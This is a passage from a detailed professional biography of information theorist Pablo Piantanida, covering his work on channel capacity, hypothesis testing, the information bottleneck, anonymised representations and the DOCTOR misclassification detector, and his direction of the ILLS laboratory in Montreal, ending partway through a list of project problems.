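# Pablo Piantanida: a professional biography, from information theory to trustworthy machine learning

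## Studies in Buenos Aires and Orsay, and a decade of communication theory (2001–2017)

Pablo Piantanida is an Argentine-trained information theorist. He is a professor at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school within Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems in Montreal. He says he now aims to build "safe and trustworthy AI systems" with techniques based on measures of information.

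Those measures come from information theory, the mathematics of how much information people can store, send or infer, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The basic one is entropy, the average uncertainty of a random quantity X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.1 this is only 0.469 bit, because the outcome is usually easy to guess. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X from seeing Y. It equals I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y.

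If a link flips 10% of bits at random and the sender transmits fair coin flips, the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each and still has 0.469 bit after seeing the output. Each received bit therefore carries 0.531 bit about the one sent. Channel capacity is the largest value of I(X;Y) over all ways of choosing the inputs, and Shannon proved that it is also the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with as few errors as one likes. Fair coin flips are the best input for this link, so its capacity is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bit per use, and a thousand uses can carry about 531 bits of message. The loss is much larger than 10% because the receiver does not know which bits were flipped.

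### Language models in Buenos Aires

Piantanida received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and his master's degree from the University of Buenos Aires, both in 2003. His earliest listed paper, from 2001, concerns signal processing for speech recognition; Claudio Estienne, of the same university, was a co-author. His master's thesis, from September 2003, is titled "Statistical language modeling using maximal entropy methods". He therefore worked on language models before he turned to communication theory.

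The same month, he and Estienne presented a method from this work at the Eurospeech conference in Geneva. Speech recognisers of the time relied on n-gram models, which predict a word from the one or two words before it by counting how often each short sequence occurs in a training text. Most possible sequences never occur in the training text, so a model that uses raw counts gives them zero probability. It also tends to overestimate the probability of sequences that occur only once or twice.

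A classic remedy is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It replaces the count r of a sequence by an adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) · E[n(r+1)] / E[n(r)]

where n(r) is the number of distinct sequences that occur exactly r times and E denotes an expected value. Suppose a text contains 1,000 word pairs in all, and that 200 distinct pairs occur once and 60 occur twice. A pair seen once then counts as 2 × 60/200 = 0.6 occurrences. Unseen pairs together receive a probability of 200/1,000, or 20%.

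The expected values are unknown, so practitioners substitute the observed counts, which have many gaps at higher frequencies. If no pair occurs exactly 38 times, every pair seen 37 times gets probability zero. Users of the method had to smooth over these gaps, with adjustments for each kind of text.

In *Maximum Entropy Good-Turing Estimator for Language Modeling*, Piantanida and Estienne treated both r and n(r) as random quantities with a joint distribution. They measured four averages on the training text and, among all distributions that match those averages, chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions. The expected values in Good's ratio then follow from a smooth formula with four parameters, which removes the gaps. They also showed that an existing family of "discounting" estimators, which subtract a little from every observed count, is a special case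 of theirs.

They justified the method by picturing a speaker whose vocabulary on a topic grows ever more slowly until entropy settles at a maximum. They did not work out the dynamics of that process, so the case for the method rests mostly on its performance. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model leaves open for the next word, so lower values are better.

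| Estimator | Spanish, 32,000 training words | Spanish with newspapers, 752,000 words | English telephone speech, 3 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Good–Turing | 219 | 739 | 534 |
| Absolute discounting | 149 | 251 | 160 |
| Linear discounting | 138 | 693 | 176 |
| Katz | 156 | 232 | 155 |
| Maximum-entropy Good–Turing | 134 | 218 | 146 |

The new estimator came first on all three texts. It beat the classical version by large margins and the best rival on each text by between 3% and 6%. The best rival differed from text to text, which is perhaps a better argument for the method than the size of the gains. In a second test, they used the estimator to re-rank 2,000 candidate transcripts for each of 5,895 sentences from a recogniser built at SRI International, a research institute in California. The share of wrong words fell from 31.8% to 30.7%, compared with 31.5% for the Katz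 estimator. The gain is modest, and they gave no confidence intervals.

### What rate can a sender promise?

Piantanida then moved to France for a doctorate at Université Paris-Sud in Orsay. His May 2007 thesis, "Multi-user information theory: State information and imperfect channel knowledge", deals with a gap between theory and real wireless systems. The capacity of 0.531 bit assumes that sender and receiver know the link flips 10% of bits, but in practice they have to estimate how the link behaves. The sender transmits a known training sequence, and the receiver compares it with what arrives. Training symbols carry no message, so designers keep the sequence short, which makes the estimate rough.

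*Outage Behavior of Discrete Memoryless Channels Under Channel Estimation Errors* (Piantanida, Matz and Duhamel, 2009) is the full version of work first presented at a conference in Seoul in 2006. Gerald Matz worked at the Vienna University of Technology, and Pierre Duhamel worked at a joint laboratory of Supélec, an engineering school near Paris, and CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research.

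Earlier work had mostly averaged the error probability over all the states the channel might be in, given the estimate. Suppose the training sequence suggests a flip rate of 10%, and the true rates compatible with it also average 10%. Averaging turns the unknown link into a single link with a 10% flip rate, whose capacity is again 0.531. But the true rate stays fixed for the whole transmission, so if it is above 10%, a sender who transmits at 0.531 exceeds the link's capacity and the message is lost.

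The alternative that Piantanida and his co-authors proposed is the "estimation-induced outage capacity". The designer first fixes an outage probability γ, the share of cases in which the system may fail. Write θ for the true state of the channel and Λ for a set of states that has probability at least 1 − γ given the estimate. When nothing but the fixed state is uncertain, the capacity is

C(γ) = max over inputs, max over Λ, min over θ in Λ, of I(X;Y_θ)

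where Y_θ is the output of the channel in state θ. Read from the right, the designer finds the worst channel in the set, picks the set and the input distribution that make this worst case as good as possible, and then builds one code that works for every channel in the set. The channels outside it are the outages.

In the example, suppose there is a 95% probability, based on the estimator's statistics, that the true flip rate is below 15%. With γ = 5%, the sender can promise 1 − h(0.15) = 0.390 bit per use. That is about a quarter less than 0.531, but it holds on 95% of links with that estimate. A longer training sequence would narrow the range and raise the promised rate, but more uses would carry no message. An engineer can use the formula to weigh this trade-off.

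Piantanida and colleagues proved that suitable codes reach this rate and that no code can exceed it. The result implies that telling only the receiver the true state would not raise the capacity, because the sender must still choose a code that works for every state in the set. The theorem covers channels with finitely many input and output symbols. They also worked through an example of a fading radio link, whose signals are continuous, but did not give a general proof for such channels.

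### Posts and collaborators

By his own account, Piantanida worked in Supélec's telecommunications department from October 2007 and joined the Laboratoire des Signaux et Systèmes (L2S) only in 2015. CentraleSupélec, the school that Supélec later became part of, instead places him at L2S from October 2007, as an associate professor of network information theory. The 2009 outage paper gives the telecommunications department's address, which is consistent with his account. L2S, where Duhamel already worked, is run jointly by CNRS, the school and the university. Piantanida later coordinated the laboratory's information theory group, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society.

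Over the following decade he published on most of the standard problems of communication among several parties. He studied secrecy with Shlomo Shamai, in particular how fast a sender can transmit messages or agree on keys when an eavesdropper has a noisy connection. He also worked with Kai Wan and Daniela Tuninetti on coded caching, in which a server stores pieces of files with users in advance and later sends combinations of pieces that serve several users at once.

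### Testing a relation from a distance

In distributed hypothesis testing, a remote sensor observes a long sequence X, and a decision-maker elsewhere observes a sequence Y. The sensor may send R bits per sample to the decision-maker, who has to decide whether the two sequences are related but does not need to recover all of X.

In the earlier example of the 10% link, Y is either a copy of X with 10% of the bits wrong or a separate run of fair coin flips. Each sequence looks like fair coin flips in both cases, so neither side can tell alone which case holds. The decision-maker may miss a real relation or declare one where none exists. The usual approach keeps the probability of the first mistake below a fixed level, while the probability of the second shrinks roughly as 2^(−nE), where n is the number of samples. The aim is to make E, the error exponent, large.

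If the decision-maker saw both sequences in full, a classical result known as Stein's lemma would give E = I(X;Y) = 0.531. After 100 samples the chance of a false declaration would then be of the order of 2^(−53), or 10^(−16). With a limited rate the best exponent is

E(R) = max I(U;Y) subject to I(U;X) ≤ R

where U is a summary that the sensor makes from X alone. Rudolf Ahlswede and Imre Csiszár proved this in 1986. The scheme behind it is fairly simple. Both sides hold a list of about 2^(nR) possible summaries, and the sensor sends the number of one that fits its sequence. The decision-maker then checks whether that summary also fits Y as closely as it should if the two were related. An unrelated Y passes the check by luck with a probability of about 2^(−n·I(U;Y)). (Machine-learning researchers know the same trade, compressing X while keeping what it reveals about Y, as the information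 bottleneck.)

At R = 1 the sensor can send X itself, and the exponent is the full 0.531. At R = 0.5 the best summary U is a copy of X with 11% of the bits wrong, since 1 − h(0.11) = 0.5. With the errors on the link included, U and Y differ in 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 18.8% of bits, so the exponent is 1 − h(0.188), or about 0.303, which is 57% of its value at R = 1.

This much was already known when Katz, Piantanida and Debbah (2016) added a second task in *Distributed Binary Detection with Lossy Data Compression*, which a journal published in 2017. They were motivated by authentication, where a receiver should first establish that data come from the legitimate sender and only then reconstruct them. The decision-maker therefore tests for a relation and, if it finds one, must also recover X to within a permitted average error, with the help of Y. Both tasks use the same R bits.

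Gil Katz and his co-authors found the exact trade-off between rate, exponent and reconstruction error when the alternative is independence. The sensor sends its message in two layers, one for the test and one for the reconstruction, with no loss in performance, a result they called "quite surprising". The required rate is the exponent plus the rate needed for reconstruction alone. In the example, a decision-maker who already has Y needs h(0.1) = 0.469 bit per sample to recover X without error. Achieving an exponent of 0.303 as well therefore requires 0.303 + 0.469 = 0.772 bit per sample.

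That result does not hold when the alternative is some other relation, for instance a flip rate of 20% where the main hypothesis has 10%. For this case, Katz and his co-authors used binning. The sensor makes a finer summary than its rate allows, sorts all possible summaries into bins, and sends only the bin number. The decision-maker then uses Y to work out which summary in the bin is the right one. Finer summaries mean more summaries in each bin, and a wrong one may fit Y by chance. This risk is greater than in ordinary data compression because the decision-maker does not yet know how closely Y follows X, which is what they want to test.

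In their best scheme, the decision-maker checks every summary in the bin and declares the main hypothesis if any of them fits Y. For flip rates of 10% and 20% and R = 0.4, the simplified bounds that Katz and colleagues use in their example give an exponent of about 0.044, compared with about 0.019 without bins and 0.053 with both sequences in full view. The drawback is that the decision-maker never identifies the right summary, so it cannot reconstruct X from it. Katz and colleagues also did not show that the scheme is the best possible. Optimal exponents for general hypotheses remained unknown, and the field is still active, with papers such as *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026).

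### The most informative bit

Piantanida's work with Georg Pichler and Matz in Vienna led to a cleaner theorem. Let X be a string of n fair bits and Y the same string after the 10% link. One person sees X and announces a single bit f(X). Another sees Y and announces a single bit g(Y). In *Dictator Functions Maximize Mutual Information*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, Pichler, Piantanida and Matz (2016) proved that the information the two announcements share, I(f(X);g(Y)), never exceeds the information between one sent bit and its received copy, here 0.531. Up to a change of sign, the announcements reach that value only if both people report the same single position. Mathematicians call a function that reports a single position a dictator. A majority vote over three positions, which one might expect to resist noise better, yields only 0.426. Earlier proofs had needed extra assumptions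 about f and g. Pichler and his co-authors removed them by bounding the Fourier coefficients of the two functions, which reduced the problem to an elementary inequality.

The theorem is a relaxed form of a conjecture that Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar made in 2013. In the conjecture, only one person has to compress to a bit, and I(f(X);Y) should also be at most 0.531. In September 2026, Vu and Tran (2026), in *Dictators are most informative*, and Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026), in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, proved it independently and by different methods. The second proof relies on extensive computation and has been fully checked in the proof language Lean. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, gave another proof, with detailed derivations by AI systems. OpenAI released two more in October. Kramer and Saglam (2026),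 in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, found a much shorter argument by induction on the number of bits.

The two-function inequality now follows from the stronger result in one line, because processing Y into a single bit cannot add information about X. Chen and colleagues, as well as Vu and Tran, credit Pichler, Piantanida and Matz with the first proof of the two-function inequality, which is eight pages long and does not use a computer.

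## The turn to machine learning (2015–2021)

Piantanida dates his work on communication networks mainly to before 2018, but he changed fields gradually. In 2015 he was still lecturing on broadcast channels, eavesdroppers and secret keys. In May 2016 he lectured in Buenos Aires on machine learning and statistics, and in September 2017 he taught a tutorial, "Information Theory and Deep Learning", at Université Paris-Saclay. He continued to publish papers on coded caching until 2022. His staff page at CentraleSupélec lists "Deep Learning" and "Safety AI" as keywords along with information theory.

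### The information bottleneck

The first link between the fields was a trade-off he already knew from distributed testing, between a short summary U of data X and the information that U keeps about a target Y. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had proposed the same trade-off in 1999 as a way to extract what matters from data, and called it the information bottleneck. As a single objective, it reads

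minimise I(X;U) − β I(U;Y)

over all ways of making U from X. In an image classifier, X is the image, Y is its correct label, and U is the network's internal description of the image, known as a representation. The first term is the number of bits that the representation keeps about the image (its complexity). I(U;Y) is the number of bits it keeps about the label (its relevance). The designer chooses β, which is the number of bits of complexity worth paying for one bit of relevance.

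For the link that flips 10% of bits, a summary of the input X keeps at most 0.64 bit about the output Y for each bit it keeps about X. The best summary is therefore empty when β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56. At β = 1.79, the best summary U is a copy of X with 11% of the bits wrong. It keeps 0.5 bit about X and 0.303 bit about Y, and the second figure equals the error exponent for that summary in distributed testing. As β grows further, U approaches X and the information it keeps about Y approaches 0.531 bit.

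The match between relevance and error exponent is general, as Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2016), in *Collaborative Information Bottleneck*, point out for testing against independence. Matías Vera and Leonardo Rey Vega worked at the University of Buenos Aires, where Piantanida had studied. The three extended the bottleneck to two parties who hold different data, X₁ and X₂, and exchange messages over several rounds. Two hospitals with different measurements of the same patients would be an example. Each party wants to learn about its own hidden target, Y₁ or Y₂. If W stands for everything they exchange, the first party's rate R₁ and relevance μ₁ must satisfy

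R₁ ≥ I(X₁;W|X₂) and μ₁ ≤ I(Y₁;W,X₁)

and the same holds for the second party with the indices swapped. The first party therefore pays only for what its messages reveal about X₁ beyond what the second party can infer from X₂. Vera and colleagues proved that these conditions describe exactly what is possible, for any number of rounds. They also studied a third party who only listens to the exchange. There they found upper and lower limits, which meet in two special cases with a single round.

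Piantanida's page in the French open archive HAL lists a first version of this work at a 2015 conference in Hong Kong and another paper on the distributed problem in Aachen in 2017. The full paper came out in a journal in 2019. In 2018 the three presented a learning algorithm with "compression-based regularization", which uses compression to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, and a paper on the role of the bottleneck in representation learning. Piantanida and Rey Vega then wrote the chapter "Information Bottleneck and Representation Learning" for a Cambridge University Press book on data science, published in 2021.

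The theorems on collaboration assume that the joint distribution of the data and targets is known. A learning system has only examples, so it cannot compute either term of the bottleneck exactly. To train real networks, Piantanida needed substitutes he could calculate from data.

### Hiding a person's identity

One such substitute appears in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues, 2018). Clément Feutry and Pierre Duhamel worked with Piantanida at L2S, and the fourth author was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer based in Montreal. They wanted to turn data about people into a form that is still useful for a task but no longer shows whose data it is. For example, a computer should be able to read a handwritten digit without identifying who wrote it.

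Their system has three neural networks. An encoder turns the input X into a representation U. A task classifier predicts the useful label Y from U, and an adversary is trained to guess the person's identity Z from U. In principle the encoder should minimise the task classifier's loss plus λ I(Z;U), where λ sets the weight of privacy. This objective resembles the bottleneck, except that it penalises only what U reveals about identity. Feutry and colleagues note that a similar objective arises in work on secrecy that Piantanida published with Joffrey Villard in 2013.

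Since I(Z;U) is out of reach for real data, they trained the encoder to minimise

L_task + λ · |L_chance − L_adv|

L_task is the task classifier's cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy on the true identities. L_chance is what the adversary's loss would be if the identities had been drawn at random. When U reveals nothing about identity, the adversary can do no better than chance, and the second term vanishes.

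An earlier method by Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky, designed to adapt a model to new kinds of data, made the adversary's loss as large as possible. That loss has no upper limit, and training was unstable when Feutry and his co-authors tried a similar objective. An adversary that is confidently wrong can also be informative, because if there are only two people, reversing its answer gives the right one. The new loss therefore pushes the adversary no further than chance.

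The order of training also affected the results. They first trained the encoder and the task classifier together, then trained the adversary while the encoder stayed fixed. After that, they alternated between updating the two classifiers and updating the encoder, so that the adversary could adapt to each change in the encoder. When they updated all three networks at once, the anonymisation was mostly either very light or very strong.

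They tested the method on three datasets:

- **Pen-digits** contains digits by 30 writers. A network trained only to identify the writer succeeded about 40% of the time, against 3.3% for chance. As λ rose, the adversary's accuracy fell steeply, while accuracy on the digits stayed within the normal range of 97.65% to 98.45%.
- **FERG** contains 55,767 synthetic images of six cartoon characters with seven facial expressions. Accuracy on expressions fell from 97.4% to 96.1%, and accuracy on identity fell from 99.97% to 63.6%. Chance is 19.8%.
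- **JAFFE** contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women. Accuracy on identity fell from 44.6% to 21.6%, but accuracy on expressions also fell, from 39.2% to 25.7%.

The method worked well on digits, where the writer's identity has little to do with the task. On FERG, the adversary still identified the character almost two-thirds of the time, so the images were not well anonymized. JAFFE had only 139 training images, and Feutry and his co-authors treated that experiment as a proof of concept.

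They also derived a limit on how accurately any attacker can identify the writer. If 30 people wrote equally many digits and U carries 1 bit of information about the writer, no classifier can name the writer more than about 40% of the time. To use this limit in practice, they had to estimate the information from the adversary's loss. A weak adversary has a high loss, which makes the data look more anonymous than they are. They did not determine how large this error can be, so the method gives no privacy guarantee.

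### Montreal, Orsay and a European fellowship

Piantanida was a visiting researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, from 2018 to 2019, and at the Orsay mathematics laboratory from 2019 to 2020. At Mila he taught a short course on information theory and deep learning in the winter of 2018–2019.

The visits coincided with an EU-funded Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, "Information Theory beyond Communications: Distributed Representations and Deep Learning", whose title reflects the change of field. According to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Information Theory beyond Communications*, a copy of the EU's open data, it was a global fellowship worth €171,349 that ran from 1 September 2018 to 31 August 2020. CentraleSupélec coordinated it, and Université de Montréal was the partner.

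The proposal combined Piantanida's expertise in information theory with a Montreal supervisor's in deep learning. Its goal was an "information theory of representation learning" built on the bottleneck, with a focus on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. *Information Theory beyond Communications*, the project's later record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, shows a broader and more practical programme. One result was that, without further assumptions about the data, no one can reliably estimate information measures of continuous quantities from a finite sample. Piantanida and his colleagues then found conditions under which such estimates come with error bounds. They also built estimators of mutual information that can guide the training of a network, and applied them to problems such as fair classification.

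CORDIS lists 27 publications for the project, none of which mentions autoencoders in its title. Six are about the privacy of smart electricity meters, whose readings can reveal what people do at home. Others are about learning from a handful of examples, and a few continue his earlier work on compression and hypothesis testing.

Sources differ on where the anonymisation paper appeared. Piantanida's own publication list places it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm in July 2018. However, CORDIS lists it as a technical report, his HAL page has no ICML entry for it, and no venue appears on the manuscript, so it is safer to treat it as a technical report. A sequel by Feutry, Piantanida and Duhamel, for partly labelled data, appeared at a signal-processing conference in 2020.

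Piantanida obtained his habilitation, the French qualification to supervise doctoral research, in May 2020. By December 2021 he was a full professor.

### DOCTOR: when to distrust a classifier

On 15 December 2021, Piantanida gave an online seminar at IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute. According to the abstract, deep learning models are "bad at signalling failure" because they tend to be highly confident even when wrong, which is dangerous in health care or self-driving cars. Another reason he gave for his research was that people with access to a trained model may be able to extract sensitive training data.

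The 2020 project report listed the detection of classification errors as a goal. This led to *DOCTOR* (2021), which Federica Granese and Marco Romanelli wrote with Daniele Gorla, Catuscia Palamidessi and Piantanida. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight. DOCTOR is a method for deciding whether to accept or reject each prediction made by a classifier that someone else has trained.

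This is again a hypothesis test with two kinds of mistake, since a detector can reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one. If the true probability of error for an input, Pe, were known, the best rule would be to reject whenever Pe/(1 − Pe) exceeds a threshold. Pe is unknown, so Granese and colleagues looked for a substitute in the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the classifier assigns to the possible classes. They defined

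g = p₁² + p₂² + …

and reject a prediction when (1 − g)/g is greater than a threshold γ. If one draws two labels at random from the classifier's own probabilities, g is the chance that they agree. It is also a measure of uncertainty in the tradition of Shannon, because −log₂ g is a variant of entropy that Alfréd Rényi introduced.

The usual baseline uses only the highest probability, so it treats a prediction with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) the same as one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the first, g = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and DOCTOR's score is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. For the second, g = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 and the score is 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. With γ = 1, DOCTOR accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

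It is not obvious that this is an improvement. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong, and the top probability is all one needs. The sum of squares can help only when the probabilities are off, and then only if they are off in a suitable way. Granese and her co-authors proved that

1 − √g − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ 1 − g + Δ

where Δ grows with the mismatch between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. With no mismatch, the first prediction's error probability must lie between 28% and 48%. This range is too wide to show that g is a better guide than the top probability, and any mismatch widens it.

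The evidence for DOCTOR therefore comes from experiments. Granese and her co-authors used seven datasets, four of images and three of written reviews, with networks that others had trained. They also tested a second version of DOCTOR that uses the top probability instead of g. For the image datasets, they tested both versions with and without shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that each method rejects when it catches 95% of the errors, so lower is better.

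| Data (classifier's accuracy) | Baseline | DOCTOR, top probability | DOCTOR, squares | Top probability, altered inputs | Squares, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95%) | 18.2 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (78%) | 40.5 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| TinyImageNet (63%) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 43.3 |
| SVHN (96%) | 38.6 | 39.7 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| Amazon Fashion (85%) | 50.1 | 26.3 | 27.1 | – | – |
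| Amazon Software (73%) | 86.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 | – | – |
| IMDb (90%) | 61.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 | – | – |

The large gains on reviews cannot come from the score. The top-probability version of DOCTOR ranks predictions in the same order as the baseline, so the two should reject the same ones, yet the table lists 26.3% for one and 50.1% for the other on Amazon Fashion. On IMDb, where a review is either positive or negative, even the sum of squares gives the same order as the baseline. The differences must come from how the experiment was run. One possible cause is the range of thresholds tried, which Granese and her co-authors say can affect the results.

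On unaltered images, where the comparison looks sounder, DOCTOR and the baseline are nearly tied. Altering the inputs helps. This classifier gets about 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right. To catch 95% of the classifier's errors, the baseline rejects about 1,730 correct predictions, while DOCTOR with altered inputs rejects about 1,320. But much of this gain comes from the alteration, which also improves the top probability. With altered inputs, the sum of squares does 1 to 2 points better than the top probability on three image datasets and half a point worse on CIFAR-10.

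Even these gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Granese and her co-authors had no separate data for tuning. They tried 24 sizes of alteration and 11 values of a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and reported the combination that did well on average across the datasets. Altering the inputs also requires the network's gradients, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide.

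They also tested it with some inputs from other datasets, which the classifier could not label correctly. When these made up a fifth of the inputs to reject on CIFAR-10, DOCTOR with altered inputs rejected 14% of correct predictions, compared with 17.2% for ODIN, a well-known detector of unfamiliar inputs. When they made up half, the figures were 15.1% and 16.1%.

Granese and her co-authors considered choosing γ the main obstacle to using DOCTOR. Setting γ for a desired balance between the two kinds of mistake takes additional labelled examples, which can be too expensive to collect.

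## Directing a French–Canadian laboratory in Montreal (2022–2026)

Piantanida became director of the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) in Montreal when it officially started on 1 January 2022. The date comes from the laboratory's entry in the French national register of research units, *ILLS International Laboratory on Learning Systems* (RNSR, 2023). CNRS founded ILLS with Université Paris-Saclay and CentraleSupélec in France, and with McGill University, Mila and the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) in Montreal. ÉTS, an engineering school, houses the laboratory. McGill University (2022) announced it on 26 April.

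The founding announcement from Mila lists five research themes:

- the fundamentals of AI
- sequential learning, in which a system learns from data as they arrive
- robust autonomous systems
- natural language and speech
- applications to computer vision, signals and information processing

These themes are broad enough to cover most of machine learning. CNRS described a narrower purpose: to develop mathematical tools that improve learning algorithms and make them more secure to use. This is close to what Piantanida was already working on. The French version of the announcement, CentraleSupélec's *Un laboratoire international d’intelligence artificielle voit le jour à Montréal*, also gives secure use as an aim, while the English version mentions only a better understanding of what AI can do and how it reaches its results.

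The partners hoped for different things. Antoine Petit, the head of CNRS, wanted closer ties with the whole Canadian AI community. Christian Casanova of ÉTS expected benefits in health, buildings, robotics and connected devices, and Romain Soubeyran of CentraleSupélec hoped to bring the research into the school's teaching. Michel Guidal of Université Paris-Saclay made the most specific commitments, saying the university would send researchers to Montreal, receive Canadian colleagues and master's trainees, and help fund doctoral theses. No partner announced a budget or a number of posts.

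### How the laboratory works

ILLS is one of CNRS's international research laboratories, where researchers from France and one partner country work together for long periods. According to CNRS, each laboratory has a five-year term and receives €75,000 to €100,000 in earmarked funding over that time. That is €15,000 to €20,000 a year, less than the salary of one French doctoral student. The partners contribute their own resources, and CNRS can add equipment, running costs and staff when it sets up a dedicated unit, but such a laboratory still depends mainly on the people its partners send.

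According to *International*, a guide from CNRS Informatics, researchers can move to an international laboratory such as ILLS for one year and extend the stay once. CNRS researchers apply by 1 December with a scientific project and letters of support, including one from the director of the host laboratory. CNRS Informatics decides in March, based on how well each project fits the laboratory and how many people have applied. University academics also need a CNRS status, which they apply for in a national campaign. Piantanida therefore has a say in who comes to ILLS from France, but CNRS Informatics makes the final choice.

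Only about ten members of the institute go to its international units each year, for six months to two years. In 2021, before ILLS existed, CNRS had 15 researchers on long stays at its four international laboratories in Canada, or about four at each.

Students also connect the partners. As of December 2026, Pablo Piantanida's Mila profile lists eight people in his group. Six are at McGill and ÉTS: three doctoral students, two master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. The other two are a doctoral student at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL and a collaborating researcher at Sorbonne Université. He co-supervises four of the eight. Both McGill doctoral students have someone else as their principal supervisor.

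The laboratory's first five-year term ends at the end of December 2026 if counted from the official start, or in April 2027 if counted from the public launch. The CNRS executive board decides on renewals, and an essential criterion is whether researchers will spend long periods at the laboratory. In November 2026, a CNRS Informatics guide still listed ILLS among its laboratories but did not mention a second term, although it reported that a sister laboratory in Singapore had begun a new term that year.

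### Present posts

Piantanida remains a full professor at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay, while directing ILLS. He is also an adjunct professor at McGill and ÉTS, and an associate academic member of Mila, where he was a visiting researcher in 2018–2019. An earlier version of his Mila profile called him an associate professor at ÉTS, probably a literal translation of *professeur associé*, the Quebec term for an adjunct. He is not on the July 2026 list of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, who are researchers at Canada's national AI institutes with long-term funding through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

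He also describes his research differently in the two versions of the profile. The earlier one emphasises safe and trustworthy AI, with privacy and fairness among his main areas. The current one adds multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems work together, and the question of when more data, computation or interaction improves a decision enough to justify using them. The designer of a remote sensor faces a similar question when deciding how many bits to send.

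### Colleagues in Montreal

Piantanida works with Jackie Cheung, a language researcher at McGill and Mila, on how people and machines understand each other in conversation. They wrote *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* with Lautaro Estienne and others. The paper extends a well-known model of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

In the original model, speaker and listener each reason about the other. Suppose there are two people in a room, Ana, who wears glasses, and Bea, who wears glasses and a hat. Someone says, "My friend wears glasses." This fits both equally well, but a speaker who meant Bea could have said "hat", which fits only her. If speakers choose each description in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to identify the right person from it, a speaker who means Ana always says "glasses", and one who means Bea says it a third of the time. The listener should therefore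 put the probability that the friend is Ana at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. A second round of the same reasoning raises this to 83%.

Each step of this reasoning increases a single quantity,

H(U|M) + α E[log L(M|U)]

where M is the intended meaning, U is what the speaker says, and L(M|U) is the probability that the listener gives to the right meaning. The first term is an entropy, and it rewards a speaker who keeps the choice of words open. The second rewards being understood, and α sets its weight (α = 1 in the example). This is a trade-off of the kind that information theorists study in data compression, where a shorter description means a less accurate reconstruction.

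The original model covers one remark by one speaker. Estienne, Cheung, Piantanida and their co-authors adapted the formula to conversations with many turns, in which both sides have private information and each remark depends on earlier ones. For instance, a patient knows the symptoms and a doctor knows what they could mean. The setting resembles the collaborative bottleneck that Piantanida had studied with Vera and Rey Vega. In reference games and simulated doctor–patient conversations, the new model behaved more consistently and collaboratively than earlier ones. The medical conversations followed templates, so it is unclear how well the method would work when people speak freely.

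Three professors at ÉTS, Ismail Ben Ayed, Jose Dolz and Éric Granger, work with him mainly on computer vision. Granger and Ben Ayed also joined him, Cheung and Mohammadhadi Shateri on a paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers into which models convert texts, images or molecules. Different models capture different aspects of their input, so it can help to train one "student" model on the embeddings of several "teachers". The new method aims for a student whose embeddings would lead to the same decisions as most of the teachers' on any task, whereas designers usually have a particular task in mind. Piantanida and his co-authors showed that the mutual information between the student's embeddings and the teachers' bounds this objective, so they could train the student to maximize that information without labelled examples. They tested the method on text, images and molecules.

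He has worked with Dolz on the reliability of image classifiers. One paper concerns CLIP, a model that links images with text and can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. Engineers often improve it for a new task by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on a few labelled images. Dolz, Piantanida and their co-authors found that the most accurate adapters did not always give the best estimates of their own uncertainty. They also showed that one existing adapter amounts to choosing the single most probable set of parameters. Their version, BayesAdapter, keeps a distribution over possible parameters, so its confidence reflects the uncertainty that remains after training on only a few images. It did well on selective classification, the problem of accepting or rejecting predictions, which DOCTOR also addresses.

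Dolz and Piantanida also contributed to THUNDER, a benchmark for models that analyse microscope images of tissue. It compares 23 models on 16 datasets and tests their robustness and uncertainty as well as accuracy, because hospitals would need to know when a model's answer is unreliable.

All three ÉTS professors are listed on a project by Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit organisation that funds research exchanges and internships. The project had six supervisors, three doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, all members of ILLS or visitors. Piantanida was probably involved, although the public description does not name him. CentraleSupélec is a partner, and the project's stated aim, "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems", is almost word for word how he describes his own research.

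The project set out three problems:

- **Errors in image segmentation.** A segmentation program labels every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them, so a program that is 99% accurate still gets about 2,600 wrong. A doctor needs to know where those pixels are, because a few errors at the edge of a tumour can matter more than many in the background.
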